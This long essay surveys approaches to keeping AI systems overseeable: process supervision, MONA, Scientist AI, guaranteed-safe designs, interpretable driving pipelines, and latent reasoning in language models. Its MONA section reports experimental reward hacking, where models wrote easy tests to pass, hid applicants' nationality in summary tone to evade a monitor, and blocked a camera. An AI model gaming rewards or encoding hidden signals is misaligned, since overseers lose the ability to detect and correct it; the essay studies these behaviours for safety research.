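| The system misreads an earlier study | Catches it only if the trial fails as a result | Catches it if someone checks the study |
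| The written steps aren't the real reasons | Lets it through if the trial succeeds | Lets it through if the steps look sound |
| Sound steps together favour one drug unfairly | Lets it through if the trial succeeds | Lets it through if experts judge each step alone |

Process supervision is most useful when results arrive late or never, as with forecasts of a policy's effects over several decades. Its main drawbacks are the expert time it requires and the mistakes that experts share.

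### Pressure to train the whole system together

Dividing a system into named parts doesn't make it readable if developers train all the parts for one final result. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi. One of its networks represents the position, another predicts how the position changes, and a third evaluates it. But training adjusted all three together, so the first network's representation doesn't have to match anything a player would recognise.

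Stuhlmüller and Byun think that either approach could become hard to abandon once adopted. If developers start with meaningful parts, they can almost always improve overall performance by adjusting the parts together. The parts then lose their separate meanings, and restoring those meanings would reduce performance. In a process-based system, one component could instead review proposed changes and reject any that blurred the parts' roles. Ought accepts that this safeguard is weaker than the pull towards end-to-end training.

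In a comment on the essay, Vendrov asks why anyone maintaining such a system would add that reviewer, since they would face strong pressure to optimise the whole system for its results. Another commenter replies that maintainers also want a system to work in unfamiliar conditions, where one trained only for results may fail in ways they don't understand. Vendrov suggests that keeping parts separate could also make commercial sense, because many products could share one vision network and split the cost of training it.

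Vendrov's point about pressure is persuasive because developers can measure a performance gain immediately, while the benefit of readable parts may appear only after something goes wrong. Under the alternatives he and the other commenter suggest, developers would keep parts separate only while doing so is cheaper or more reliable.

By 2026, developers had a strong practical reason to supervise steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, reports that a single reward at the end becomes less informative per step as tasks get longer. Feedback on steps has therefore become a central technical problem. But much of this work uses that feedback to help a system reach a better final result, which differs from Ought's proposal.

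*OpenReward* (2025) describes a model trained to judge long answers using tools such as search. Rewarding tool use improved the model's work, but the training gave that reward only when the final judgment was correct. The model searched too much without that condition, and too little when the training rewarded only the final judgment.

Supervisors can also misjudge individual steps. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes process supervision as denser and potentially harder to game than outcome supervision, but warns that a model can learn to obscure its reasoning or manipulate its monitors.

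### Approving an action without rewarding its consequences

Supervised steps can also mislead people when training adds up the rewards for each step. Suppose the drug-trial system receives one score for its summary of earlier studies and another for its final recommendation. It might learn to write a summary that makes a weak recommendation look good without saying anything false.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove the reward for such plans. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action

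$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{j-i} r(s_j,a_j)\right] \right)$

where $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. The sum makes an early action more attractive if it leads to high rewards later. MONA removes the sum:

$a_i = \arg\max_a \left( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \right)$

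Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that look useful to the overseer.

In one of the MONA experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Suppose, using invented scores, that thorough and easy tests both get 0.9 for correctness, and that the program passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. The test-writing score has a tenth of the weight of the program score, so the totals are $0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69$ for thorough tests and $0.09 + 1 = 1.09$ for easy ones. Ordinary training uses the total, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the 0.09 alone, which is the same for both kinds of test, so it does not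 favour easy ones.

The researchers compared the two methods using exactly the same rewards in three environments.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Easy tests and poor programs that passed them | Lower training reward, but better programs on separate tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hid the nationality in the rewritten text | Decisions that didn't depend on nationality |
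| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box, as intended |

In the loan experiment's invented data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor read everything the model wrote and penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model soon avoided almost all penalties, but it still scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

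It did this by changing the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the new summary stressed how little income was left after expenses. Each summary was easy to read, but a person looking at one alone would probably not have noticed the code. The researchers detected it by changing the nationality and watching the decisions change.

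These were small tests. The two language tasks had two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the camera task took place on a grid of squares. The programming model was also told to write incorrect solutions, so that training would have something to improve.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In the safest version Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. In a less restrictive version, the overseer judges whether it would help if the AI system continued the task. The overseer could also consult a prediction market or run a simulation. In the least restrictive version, the overseer waits for the real result and bases approval on that, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

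The researchers tested a version near that end of the range in the loan environment. They let a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the result to score the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality, this time in a code that influenced the frozen copy. An overseer who tries to improve approval by checking what happens next can therefore bring back the behaviour MONA is meant to prevent.

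Heath (2026) replaced perfect approval in the camera task with approval from a trained classifier in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original experiment's published data, the ordinary system cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. With Heath's best trained overseer, the system was also never observed cheating, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

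This doesn't show that realistic approval is safe, because a system that usually fails has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. More training might have improved the system or brought the cheating back.

MONA also does nothing to prevent harm within a single step. In the programming environment, for example, a model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Developers therefore have to make steps small enough to judge, but a very capable system might do serious damage in one short step. It could also mislead the overseer about the step they are judging.

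The system's internal reasoning can stay opaque too. Under MONA, a network could work for hours in unreadable vectors before proposing an action, as long as the overseer judged only the proposal. Training would not reward it for a scheme that brings benefits later, but it might still have acquired longer-term goals some other way. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee how the system will behave.

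MONA's creators don't recommend it for current systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two of Xiaomi's language models, describes such correction. An AI grader gave zero reward to attempts it confirmed as cheating, and these stayed below 2 per cent throughout training. That figure excludes any cheating the grader missed. MONA is designed for cases where nobody can recognise the cheating.

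### Whether approved steps can be superhuman

If people have to approve every step, a system may have trouble doing better than people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it can, under ideal conditions. Suppose an expert policy $\pi$ has expected total reward $V_\pi(s)$ from situation $s$, and the overseer's approval correctly measures how much reward the expert would earn after each possible action. Then MONA's policy satisfies

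$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \geq V_\pi(s)$

in every situation. It chooses the best next action, assuming that the expert takes over afterwards, and repeating this can produce better results than copying the expert.

Such accurate approval is hard to get. A system halfway through developing a drug might propose asking a supplier an odd question about how the compound was stored, and that question could save the project. To reward the system for finding it, the reviewer would have to rate it above a thousand others that look just as sensible, without having done the preceding months of work. Doing that reliably might require repeating much of the project.

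The loss may be greatest for steps meant to gather information, because their value often depends on a suspicion the system can't easily explain. The researchers also accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because the move's benefit surprised human experts.

The theorem and this objection are compatible. The steps people approve can still be superhuman, because people can sometimes recognise a good proposal they couldn't have found themselves. A system could search through far more drug combinations than a research team and present one whose advantages experts can verify. But a system that needs approval would lose discoveries whose value becomes clear only after someone acts on them. Developers could have AI assistants explain or debate the proposals, which would help only as far as those assistants were reliable.

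This cost is easiest to accept when a strange action could do irreversible harm, which isn't the case in Go.

### Predicting without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue in the world, whereas MONA keeps the agent and supervises its actions. One part of the Scientist AI generates theories that could explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts express uncertainty as probabilities.

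For the drug trial, such a system might give a 60 per cent probability to the theory that the drug lowers blood pressure through one mechanism, and 30 per cent to the theory that it works through another. It would then estimate the risk of a serious side effect under each theory. A doctor could read the theories, look for evidence against them, and decide whether to run the trial.

A prediction can influence what it predicts. If a system predicts that a drug company will fail, investors may sell its shares and make the failure more likely. A system rewarded when its published predictions come true could learn to make self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest using a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the world, and limiting the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read its answer.

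Someone could still build an agent from a system that only makes predictions. A program could use the predictor to find which of a million actions was most likely to produce a profit, carry out that action, and repeat. The SmartVault's planner used a predictor in this way. A Scientist AI could also check another agent's proposed actions for harm, but the agent might find dangerous actions that it misses.

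The theories would have to be honest as well as readable. A system that learned to give explanations people find convincing could leave out what it had actually concluded, as the SmartVault's human simulator did. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan for keeping the proposed system from becoming an agent, so its safety at a superhuman level remains a hypothesis.

### Proving that a system stays within limits

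*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of designs that would require evidence before a system acts. Each design combines three components.

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

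The guarantee might take the form

$\Pr_M(H \mid \pi) \leq \epsilon$

where $M$ is the world model, $H$ is a violation of the specification, $\pi$ is the system's policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable probability. The policy can come from an opaque network, because people need to trust only the model, the specification and the verifier.

Suppose a system adjusts each patient's dose during a drug trial. The world model contains equations for how quickly the body absorbs and removes the drug. The specification sets a maximum concentration in the blood. A verifier might prove that the chance of exceeding it is at most one in a million. But if a patient takes another medicine that slows the drug's removal, and the model doesn't include that effect, the patient may receive too much even though the proof is correct.

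The risk that the model is incomplete can easily be larger than the risk stated in the certificate. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model leaves out something important, people can't be more than about 99 per cent sure of the guarantee, however small the proven risk is. They would need separate evidence that such an omission was unlikely or would do little harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues think developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems should have to provide high-confidence safety evidence, as builders of critical infrastructure do. They argue that this could be feasible and that the resulting systems could remain competitive. The claim is easier to believe for a dosing device than for an agent with internet access, because a few equations can describe much of what the device affects.

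Computers can already check proofs that people find unreadable, as OpenAI's mathematical results in Lean show. For an agent that acts in the world, writing the model and the specification is harder than checking the proof. A model detailed enough to predict the effects of an economic policy might be so large that no person could check it, and an overseer would then have to find out whether to trust the model.

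## What self-driving cars show about end-to-end control

Driving is one of the few tasks that companies have automated both with and without readable steps. They have put both kinds of system on public roads, so driving is a good place to look for evidence on whether readable steps reduce performance.

### Pipelines and single networks

The traditional design is a pipeline with four stages.

1. Perception finds the lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights around the car.
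2. Prediction estimates where other road users will go.
3. Planning chooses a path and a speed.
4. Control turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

Each stage outputs its result in a format that engineers defined, such as a list of vehicles with their positions and speeds. People can read this output even if the stage itself is a neural network that nobody can interpret, whereas an end-to-end network has no intermediate outputs in such a format.

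The difference matters most after an accident. Suppose a car hits a cyclist at dusk, and an engineer has a full recording.

| Question | Pipeline | End-to-end network |
|---|---|---|
| Did the car detect the cyclist? | Read the list of detected objects | Probe the activations, or edit the footage and see whether the steering changes |
| Where did it expect the cyclist to go? | Read the predicted path | There may be no separate prediction |
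| Why did it take this path? | Compare the planner's scores for the alternatives | Compare its output on similar footage |
| How can developers fix it? | Repair one stage and replay the recording | Add training examples and retest the whole network |

The robotaxi company Waymo gave an explanation of the first kind in February 2024, when it recalled 444 cars after two minor collisions. Waymo said a software error could make its cars wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. Engineers can tell from this explanation which stage to examine.

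Some designs fall in between. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes a network that first estimates a few quantities chosen by people, such as the distance to surrounding cars. If the car acts on those numbers alone, they form an interpretable bottleneck.

### NVIDIA's steering network

A neural network first steered a car on public roads in 1989. In 2016, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA returned to the idea with far more data and computing power. They collected data from about 72 hours of human driving and trained a network with about 250,000 weights to turn the image from one camera into a steering command (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016).

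Good drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back into it. The researchers therefore altered some images to look as if the car was off-centre or pointing the wrong way. They labelled each with the steering that would correct the error within two seconds.

On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each human intervention lasted six seconds, as the researchers assumed in their simulations, the driver would have intervened about once every five minutes.

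Bojarski and colleagues argue that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection because people find them easy to interpret, and that meeting these goals doesn't guarantee the best driving. End-to-end training can adjust every part of a network to improve the final result. When their network processed an image of an unpaved road, its early layers clearly showed the road's outline, although nobody had trained it to find one. But the researchers couldn't say where feature detection ended and steering began. They didn't test a pipeline with separate steps for these tasks on the same routes, so their claim that end-to-end training would eventually perform better was a prediction.

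### How many examples each design needs

The same month, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), two researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued against end-to-end training in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. They considered failures that must be extremely rare. If a system fails once in a billion cases, testers need about a billion cases to see one failure. Testing an end-to-end system to that standard therefore takes an enormous amount of data, and training it probably takes more.

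Now suppose that an accident happens only when $T$ separate things go wrong together, for example when the camera and the radar both miss the same vehicle. Let $z_t$ be the event that part $t$ fails. If the failures are nearly independent,

$\Pr[z_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge z_T] \leq c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[z_t]$

where $c$ limits how much more likely a failure becomes once the others have happened. A value of 1 is enough if the failures are fully independent. In the paper's example, three parts each fail once in a million cases and $c$ is 1.1, so all three fail together about once in $10^{18}$ cases.

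By the paper's formula, about 16 million test cases without a failure in any part would establish this with 95 per cent confidence. For an end-to-end system, the same number of cases would show only that it fails less than about once in 1.4 million cases. The claimed exponential advantage arises because the guaranteed failure rate shrinks exponentially as parts are added, while the amount of data needed hardly grows.

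The argument relies on three main assumptions.

- **Labels.** Developers can get training data for every stage. End-to-end training needs only the final command.
- **Independence.** The parts rarely fail for the same reason.
- **A complete list.** The system almost never fails when all the listed parts work. The paper's example of such a failure is a tyre that suddenly explodes.

Independence is the most fragile of these. If a kind of storm that appears in one case in 10 million blinded all three parts, each part could still pass its own one-in-a-million test. But they would fail together at least once in 10 million cases, about 75 billion times as often as calculated.

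The list of failures can also be incomplete for more ordinary reasons than an exploding tyre. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could respond dangerously to a hazard they had detected. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, they could slow down for standing water on a fast road but fail to stop.

Later theory supports part of the argument. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies models that apply one learned rule $T$ times in a row, as a language model does when it writes one token after another. The number of examples needed doesn't grow with $T$ if the training data includes every intermediate step, but it can grow, at most in proportion to $T$, if the data includes only the final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites a proof that for some problems, any end-to-end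 learner needs this many examples. Finding a good model can also be computationally hard, even when learning the individual steps is easy.

However, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs the opposite case, in which every possible rule for the steps leads to the same final answers. An end-to-end learner therefore needs no training examples, while learning the steps requires many.

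These results suggest that feedback on steps often saves data, but the saving they find is proportional to the number of steps, not exponential. They concern a different kind of problem and don't show whether a camera and a radar fail independently. In practice, companies have collected enough data for end-to-end networks to handle ordinary roads. The argument is stronger for rare events. NVIDIA's own paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) states that the performance of end-to-end systems "remains brittle" in unusual, dangerous situations, where training examples are sparse.

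### Driving systems in 2026

The largest developers now use learned networks for most of the driving task. In early 2024, Tesla said version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a single network trained on video. The British company Wayve built its business on end-to-end learning and offers its software to carmakers.

Waymo also trains large models across perception, prediction and planning. But it says these models produce readable descriptions of objects and roads as well, and that a separate layer checks a proposed path before the car follows it. This resembles the designs in which an opaque component makes proposals and a simpler one can reject them.

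Developers can now train a driving system as a whole and still have it report which vehicles it has detected, so they no longer have to choose between a pure pipeline and a pure network. These reports help an investigator, but the steering might not depend on them.

### Investigations and crash records

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is examining how Tesla's FSD copes with sun glare, fog and dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras are impaired and alert the driver, but in these cases it failed to do so in time. Tesla updated the software, but later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

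FSD relies only on cameras, and fog can blind all of them at once. The Mobileye argument assumes that such shared failures are rare. NHTSA found that in each of the crashes it describes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". This suggests that investigators can get some information about detected objects even from Tesla's system.

A separate investigation concerns Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports 62 complaints by December 2025, across 2.9 million vehicles, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* on filings that list FSD, or Tesla's older Autopilot system, as active in the crashes. This doesn't establish that the software caused them.

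Tesla has also begun to remove the driver. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a small number of taxis without a steering wheel or pedals started commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. In October, NHTSA began assessing a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

Waymo has a much longer record without drivers, with more than 100 million miles driven by July 2025. The company says its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses by journalists support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

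The same cars have made mistakes that a learner driver would know to avoid. School officials in Austin documented 19 times the cars illegally passed stopped school buses, once while a pupil was still in the road. Waymo identified a software problem, updated its fleet and filed a recall in December 2025. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

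Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that Waymo's cars also drove onto closed sections of freeway in construction zones at least 13 times. California barred them from its freeways in November, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country.

These cases show that engineers can identify a faulty behaviour and still struggle to correct it. Being able to read the system's intermediate stages would help them find the cause, but the repair would still have to work in every situation where the behaviour occurs.

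Outsiders usually can't examine the cause. NHTSA's page on the low-visibility investigation listed 55 documents, and Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all either were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Even if a developer can understand its system, the public learns little about it when the developer keeps the records secret.

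### Why the fleets don't give a clean comparison

Waymo's record does not establish that readable structure makes cars safer, because the two fleets also differ in almost everything else.

| | FSD in private Teslas | Waymo robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar |
| Supervision | A driver who must be ready to take over | Nobody at the wheel |
| Roads | Wherever the owners drive | Chosen areas of certain cities |
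| Crash data | Possibly incomplete, according to NHTSA | From a fleet that the company owns |

Human supervision alone could give the system that makes more mistakes the lower crash rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every dangerous mistake causes a crash unless a human driver catches it. A supervised system that makes one every 10,000 miles, with a driver who catches 99 per cent of them, would crash once every million miles. A driverless system that makes one every 500,000 miles would crash twice as often, although it makes one-fiftieth as many mistakes.

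A self-driving car's safety also depends on its sensors. Radar works in fog whether its readings go into a pipeline or a single network, so adding it might have prevented some of the FSD crashes without any change in architecture.

Deaths are also too rare for quick comparisons. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. At 2 million miles a week, Waymo's pace in late 2025, that would take almost two and a half years. If the software changed during that time, the earlier miles might not count as evidence about the new version.

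A proper test would compare two systems with the same sensors, training data and routes, only one of which has readable steps. No company has published such a test for a whole fleet. The closest evidence comes from research models that write sentences about their driving.

### Models that explain their driving

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both text and a driving plan. Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA released in 2025, first writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because of speed bumps ahead. A separate component, the decoder, then produces a path for roughly the next six seconds.

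NVIDIA reports that in challenging cases the model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that produced only a path. In simulation it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. In this comparison, producing readable text improved performance. The model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, which is fast enough for a moving car.

But the decoder receives the model's internal representations of both the images and the text, so information can affect the path without appearing in the explanation. The model may drive better because training on explanations taught it what to look for, rather than because it acts on the explanation it has just written.

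NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to make the text and the path agree. A simple program compared the steering and speed changes described in the text with those in the path and gave a reward of 1 if both matched and 0 otherwise. A model could earn this reward by describing a path it was going to take anyway. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns of the same danger in models that derive text and path from shared visual features.

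### Changing the explanation

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation affects its driving by replacing the explanation and keeping the images the same. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this test at Uber's autonomous vehicle laboratory on the ORION model and two versions of Alpamayo.

ORION's explanations agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did. But when researchers gave ORION one of its own explanations for braking, the text affected its predicted path regardless of its meaning. The original text shortened the path in 81.9 per cent of steps, and the same words shuffled did so in 81.4 per cent. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the average effect.

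Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of text. On an empty road, text about a non-existent car made it brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled about 20 metres less than normal. On another route it got stuck in all four trials, partly because it hallucinated obstacles. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. However, the simulator's images differ from the model's training footage, and the model may have relied on the text more than usual because it had trouble with the images. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat these effect sizes as upper limits.

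*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on recordings of real driving. The researchers measured how far each edit to the text moved the planned path, subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. They also checked whether the path ended up on the side the original text named. The percentages for the edits below come from their published distances.

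| Model | Rewriting the stated decision | Deleting the text | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 8–10% of the effect of blanking the cameras | 19–26% | 89–93% of cases |
| ORION | No clear effect | 7% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 19% | Almost none | 46% |

Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed its path no more than paraphrasing the explanation did. The model apparently doesn't need the explanation, though a false one can mislead it. This fits the Uber result reasonably well. The text affects the path somewhat, but on familiar images the camera input affects it much more.

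The figure of 46 per cent is no better than a coin toss, but it may understate how well Alpamayo's path matches its text. The text often describes a small nudge within the lane, while a bend in the road can move the end of the path several metres the other way. The path could then follow the stated nudge and still end on the "wrong" side. By contrast, AutoVLA's text usually names the right direction, but changing that text has a fairly small effect on where the car goes.

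In another test, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, but the new paths didn't always match the explanations.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it tested models on what would happen if a scene were different. Across models, answering these questions correctly did not correlate significantly with planning accurate paths. Many models either overreacted to the imagined change or planned the same path as before.

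Training may reduce the gap. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a model that scores whether an explanation fits the scene and follows logically from step to step. Using this score as a reward improved faithfulness by 4 and 18 per cent over two other training methods, and driving performance was competitive. There is still the usual risk that a model trained this way will learn only to satisfy the scorer.

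Another proposal, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), would compare the text with the planned path while the car is moving. A contradiction would be a useful warning, but agreement would be weaker evidence of safety, because ORION's text agreed with its driving even though the text's meaning had no influence on the driving.

A sentence such as "I slowed down for the pedestrian" is therefore a hypothesis about why the car slowed down. An investigator can test it by running the model again with different text, or with the pedestrian removed from the images.

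### From cars to more general systems

Driving is a narrow task in which the system controls one vehicle and plans a few seconds ahead. It can make most decisions without writing anything, just as a person brakes before putting the reason into words. Weak links between text and action in cars therefore don't imply equally weak links in language models working on long problems, which may need the written steps to reach the answer.

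In other respects, opaque systems are easier to oversee in cars than in many other uses. Their failures are usually visible, and most adults can recognise them. The school officials in Austin didn't need access to Waymo's software to know that its cars were wrong to pass stopped school buses. Companies can also compare their cars with an enormous record of human driving. People would have neither advantage in judging, say, a superhuman agent's economic plan.

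## Whether language models gain by reasoning without words

A fair comparison is easier to run with language models than with cars, because researchers can train two small models on the same text, let only one reason in vectors, and give both the same tests. Several groups have run similar experiments since 2024. Their results give a rough idea of how much capability a developer would lose by keeping the reasoning in words.

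### What a word leaves out

An ordinary language model computes a long vector in its top layer, uses it to choose one token, and then discards it. Only the token goes back into the bottom layer for the next step. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, point out that a token can carry at most

$\log_2 |V|$

bits of information, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Their own model has 100,352 tokens, which gives about 16.6 bits. Its top-layer vector has 1,536 numbers, which take up 24,576 bits if each is stored in 16 bits. That is nearly 1,500 times as much, though many of those bits are probably noise or repetition.

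The model can also look up some activations from earlier tokens, but only in layers above the ones that produced them.

A vector might also hold several possible next steps at once. Suppose a model searching for a way through a maze comes to four corridors. In text it has to pick one or discuss all four, but in a vector it could give each corridor a weight and narrow the choice later. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues make this argument in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), and add that most words in a chain of thought are there for fluency and contribute little to the reasoning.

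### What text has in its favour

Training is much faster with text than with vectors, because the training program already has the whole text and can process every position at the same time. If each position also needs the vector from the position before it, the program has to process the positions in order. A text of 8,192 tokens then takes 8,192 consecutive steps instead of one pass.

Models also learn to reason from human writing. People have written out a vast number of proofs, calculations and arguments step by step, and a model can imitate them, but nobody has a similar collection of good reasoning in vectors.

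Choosing a word also removes small errors, because a slightly wrong vector usually still leads to the same word. If the vector goes straight back into the network instead, its errors can grow. When Wang, Cai and their co-authors trained a model with only one or two passes over each text, its feedback became unstable when they ran it for longer than in training. Using three passes for 3 per cent of the training batches fixed this.

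### COCONUT, step by step

Hao and colleagues at Meta built COCONUT ("chain of continuous thought"), the best-known system that reasons in vectors. They started from GPT-2, a 2019 model whose base version has about 124 million weights, and trained it in stages.

1. The model learns from questions with written solutions.
2. The researchers replace the first written step with one or two "continuous thoughts". For each of these, the model's final vector goes straight back in as the next input, without passing through a word.
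3. They replace the first two written steps, then the first three, and eventually all of them.
4. At every stage, training scores only the remaining text and the answer. It never checks whether the vectors match the sentences they replaced.

The researchers tested the model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and on two sets of logic puzzles with invented words. In the harder set, ProsQA, the model must find a chain of statements that leads from a starting point to the right category, among many dead ends.

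| Method | School mathematics | ProntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (harder logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| COCONUT | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| COCONUT's stages, with blank "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| COCONUT's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| COCONUT without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |

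COCONUT beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but a version with blank tokens in place of the vectors did just as well. The improvement therefore came mostly from gradually removing the written steps during training, and the vectors added little or nothing. Hao and colleagues accept that computing capacity may not be what limits a model on these puzzles.

The vectors did help with mathematics, where COCONUT scored 10 points higher than the version with blank tokens, but it scored almost 9 points lower than written reasoning. COCONUT took less computation, using about 8 tokens and vectors per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning. When the researchers trained models to skip steps in written reasoning, accuracy fell quickly, so vectors may be a good choice when a developer has to limit a model to a few steps.

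There is some evidence that the vectors held several options at once. When the researchers made the model switch to words after its first vector in one puzzle, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a branch called "lempus". After the second vector, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which belongs to a different branch. It could not have done this if the first vector had held only the "lempus" branch. But the versions without vectors solved the puzzles about as often, so this ability wasn't necessary for the model's high score.

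Without the stages, COCONUT did no better than a model that answered immediately. It needed written solutions as well as questions and answers to learn to reason in vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced COCONUT on larger models, including one with 4 billion weights.

### Running the same layers again

Looped transformers also do extra computation without writing it out, by repeating layers before they choose each word. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion weights that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, repeats only a middle block. Its scores on reasoning tests improved with more loops, until it was using about as much computation as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. This doesn't mean that it performed as well as a model of that size.

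Looping saves memory more clearly than it saves computation. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block twice makes a model perform as if it had about 1.38 times as many weights. If the block makes up most of the network, the second run nearly doubles the computation for each token. An ordinary model with twice as many weights would use about as much computation as the looped model and would probably perform better, but it would need twice the memory.

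The developers of Ouro, another looped model, reported that versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Ouro runs its layers four times, so the larger version does about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion weights. Its advantage is therefore mostly in memory too. One reader of the paper on Loopie, a larger looped model, similarly calculated that looping made computation about 30 per cent faster, apparently through better use of memory.

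None of these results shows a saving as large as the 50 to 90 per cent that Kahn reports, and his article doesn't name the studies behind that figure. Even so, companies are adopting the design. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, for example, runs its middle layers three times for each token.

### A private vocabulary

A model can also reason in tokens that aren't words, rather than in vectors. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) adds new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with no meaning at first, and has the model reason in them. The paper calls this an "abstract chain of thought". In training, the model alternates between proposing a sequence of the new tokens while it can see a written solution and learning from that sequence. Finally, it learns to produce such sequences from the question alone.

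These tokens carry no more information than words do. Each token from a set of 1,024, for example, would carry at most 10 bits, less than an ordinary token. So if a model did well with them, the reason would have to be that it no longer used tokens for grammar and fluency. Training is easier with these tokens than with vectors, because the program can process a finished sequence all at once.

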